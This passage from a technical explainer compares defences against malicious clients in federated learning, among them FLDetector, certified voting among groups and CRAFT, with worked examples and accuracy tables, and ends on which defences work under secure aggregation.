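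In the MNIST test, accuracy remained stable however often the attackers changed. On CIFAR-10, DynaBRO did much better than momentum when many machines were malicious at once, and slightly worse when few were. All the machines drew on the same data, and extending DynaBRO to clients with different data is still an open problem, so it suits a data centre better than a network of phones.

Momentum has a more basic problem with phones. Allouah and colleagues point out that the server may select each client in only a few rounds, which leaves few past updates to average. If a phone takes part only once, it has no earlier updates to include in the average.

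### Checking a client against its own record

FLDetector uses history to identify malicious clients instead of smoothing their updates. It predicts each client's next update from the last one and from how far the global model has moved since:

predicted update = last update + H · (change in the global model)

The server uses recent rounds to calculate H, an estimate of how updates normally change when the model moves. Suppose an honest client's training moves the model a tenth of the way towards 3.0 each round. The client sends an update of 0.1 when the model is at 2.0 and 0.07 when it is at 2.3. H is then −0.1, which predicts the second update exactly. A compromised client that always sends the update needed to move the model to 5.0 sends 3.0 and then 2.7, while the server predicts 2.97 for the second update.

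The server averages these prediction errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into distinct groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training, which undoes any damage those clients had already done. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, FLDetector found most attackers, and the server could then use a robust rule to train an accurate model with the remaining clients.

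FLDetector did much worse in later tests. In Dao and colleagues' repeated attack on CIFAR-10, it caught only 20% of the malicious updates, and 60% of the updates it flagged were benign. On FEMNIST, 10.6% of the flagged updates were malicious, about the same as if the server had flagged clients at random. That test ran for 100 rounds with 30 of 3,550 clients in each, so the average client took part less than once and FLDetector had almost no repeat updates from the same client to compare.

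Differences between clients' data also cause detection errors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often fails to identify attackers accurately because honest clients' updates differ so much. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when backdoor and untargeted attacks occur together. As described earlier, the consistent attack of Xie, Fang and Gong also defeated FLDetector.

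Multi-Krum, a simpler detector that keeps several updates instead of one, did better on CIFAR-10, where it caught 83% of the malicious updates. It caught only 26% on FEMNIST. In both tests, Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of attackers in each round, which a real operator wouldn't know.

In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues treat the models that clients send over successive rounds as a time series and look for anomalies. They designed their filter, FLANDERS, for cases where malicious clients far outnumber honest ones. They say existing defences can handle at most 25% to 50% malicious clients. But a filter that depends on earlier rounds has little history to compare against when the attack comes early or the clients are new.

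### Letting separately trained models vote

Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of malicious clients cannot change a prediction, whatever they send. One such defence divides the clients into separate groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote among their predictions for each input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. Each malicious client can at worst move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe against c malicious clients if:

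c < (a − b) / 2

Suppose 100 clients are split into 20 groups of five, each group trains one model, and the majority vote decides the answer. If 17 models classify a digit as a seven and three as a one, the answer "seven" is safe against any six malicious clients. Repeating or scaling the attack makes no difference, because a corrupted model still has only one vote. But the guarantee applies to each input separately, and an image on which the models disagree more may have no protection.

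Even a unanimous vote protects against malicious clients only if they number fewer than half the groups. Ten hospitals that train in pairs can certify a prediction against at most two attackers. If each hospital trains alone, they can certify it against four, but they no longer share training. Using more groups protects against more attackers, but each model learns from less data. The operator must also train and run many models instead of one, which may be impractical on phones.

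FLCert, a defence of this kind, failed against the consistent attack of Xie, Fang and Gong. The failure fits this limit, because 240 of the 1,440 clients were fake and even a unanimous vote among 480 groups of three could certify robustness against only 239.

### Recent tests with more than a third malicious

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, FLPoison, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences under three versions of federated learning. Its survey of the attacks finds that Krum, the median and the geometric median can counter crude attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs, but that attacks imitating the statistics of honest updates are harder to detect. The survey lists most of the model-poisoning attacks under FedSGD, a version in which each client takes one training step per round. Results from this setting may not hold for clients that take more steps.

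*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) used this single-step version to test a new defence called CRAFT. The server compresses and decompresses each update and records five measurements, such as how much detail the compression loses. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains a majority of clients and reduces the weight of clients far from its centre. A client at the cluster's edge keeps about 6% of its weight, and one three times as far from the centre keeps less than 0.1%. Finally, the server takes a weighted median.

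In the main experiments, nine of 25 clients (36%) were malicious, and all clients had similar data. The next table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three of the six untargeted attacks. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Rule | Small hidden shifts | Honest average reversed and enlarged | Same direction every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Median | 34.8 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
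| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 48.0 | 57.4 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| CRAFT | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

The median did badly against all three attacks even though the attackers were a minority. DnC, which removes clients that stand out along a suspicious direction, came close to CRAFT here and beat it under all six attacks on a set of shopping records. But DnC needs the expected number of attackers as an input, whereas CRAFT only assumes that they are fewer than half.

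For the attack in the table's middle column, Shome and Eiers also measured how much of the total weight the attackers kept as their number grew.

| Malicious clients | Weight the attackers kept |
|---|---|
| 8% | practically none |
| 24% | less than 0.00001% |
| 32% | 0.029% |
| 40% | 0.62% |
| 44% | 1.36% |

When up to 32% of clients were malicious, no attacker got inside the majority cluster. At 40% and 44%, about one in 20 did, and the weight attackers kept rose more than twentyfold. That weight was still small, but these figures come from a case that favours the defence. With more varied client data and an attack designed to stay close to honest updates, the attackers' weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21%. The experiments did not include backdoors.

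The share of attackers was also the same in every round. If a server instead drew 25 phones at random from a population with 36% compromised, attackers would be the majority in about 7% of rounds, and CRAFT could then misclassify them as the honest cluster.

### What the server has to see

Most of these defences compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

| Defence | What the server needs |
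|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, FoolsGold, DnC, CRAFT | every update in the round |
| FLDetector, FLANDERS | every update, and a record of who sent it |
| Geometric median | sums, if clients report their own weights honestly |
| Centred clipping | the sum, if clients clip their own updates honestly |
| Voting among groups | the sum for each group |

A server can approximate the geometric median by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the clients' updates, where each update's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate. Clients can calculate these weights themselves, so the server needs only sums across clients. But a malicious client could gain influence by claiming that its update is very close to the estimate.

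Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, since the server can send out the centre v and let each client clip its own update. But a malicious client would skip the clipping, so the server would need a proof that each hidden update stays within the limit. Lycklama and colleagues developed proofs like this for norm clipping, and proofs for centred clipping would need similar computing time and bandwidth.

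Voting avoids this problem because the server can average each group's updates under secure aggregation without inspecting individual updates. Smaller groups give less privacy, though. If ten hospitals train in pairs, the server learns the sum of each pair's updates instead of the sum of all ten, and either hospital in a pair can subtract its own update from that sum to recover its partner's.
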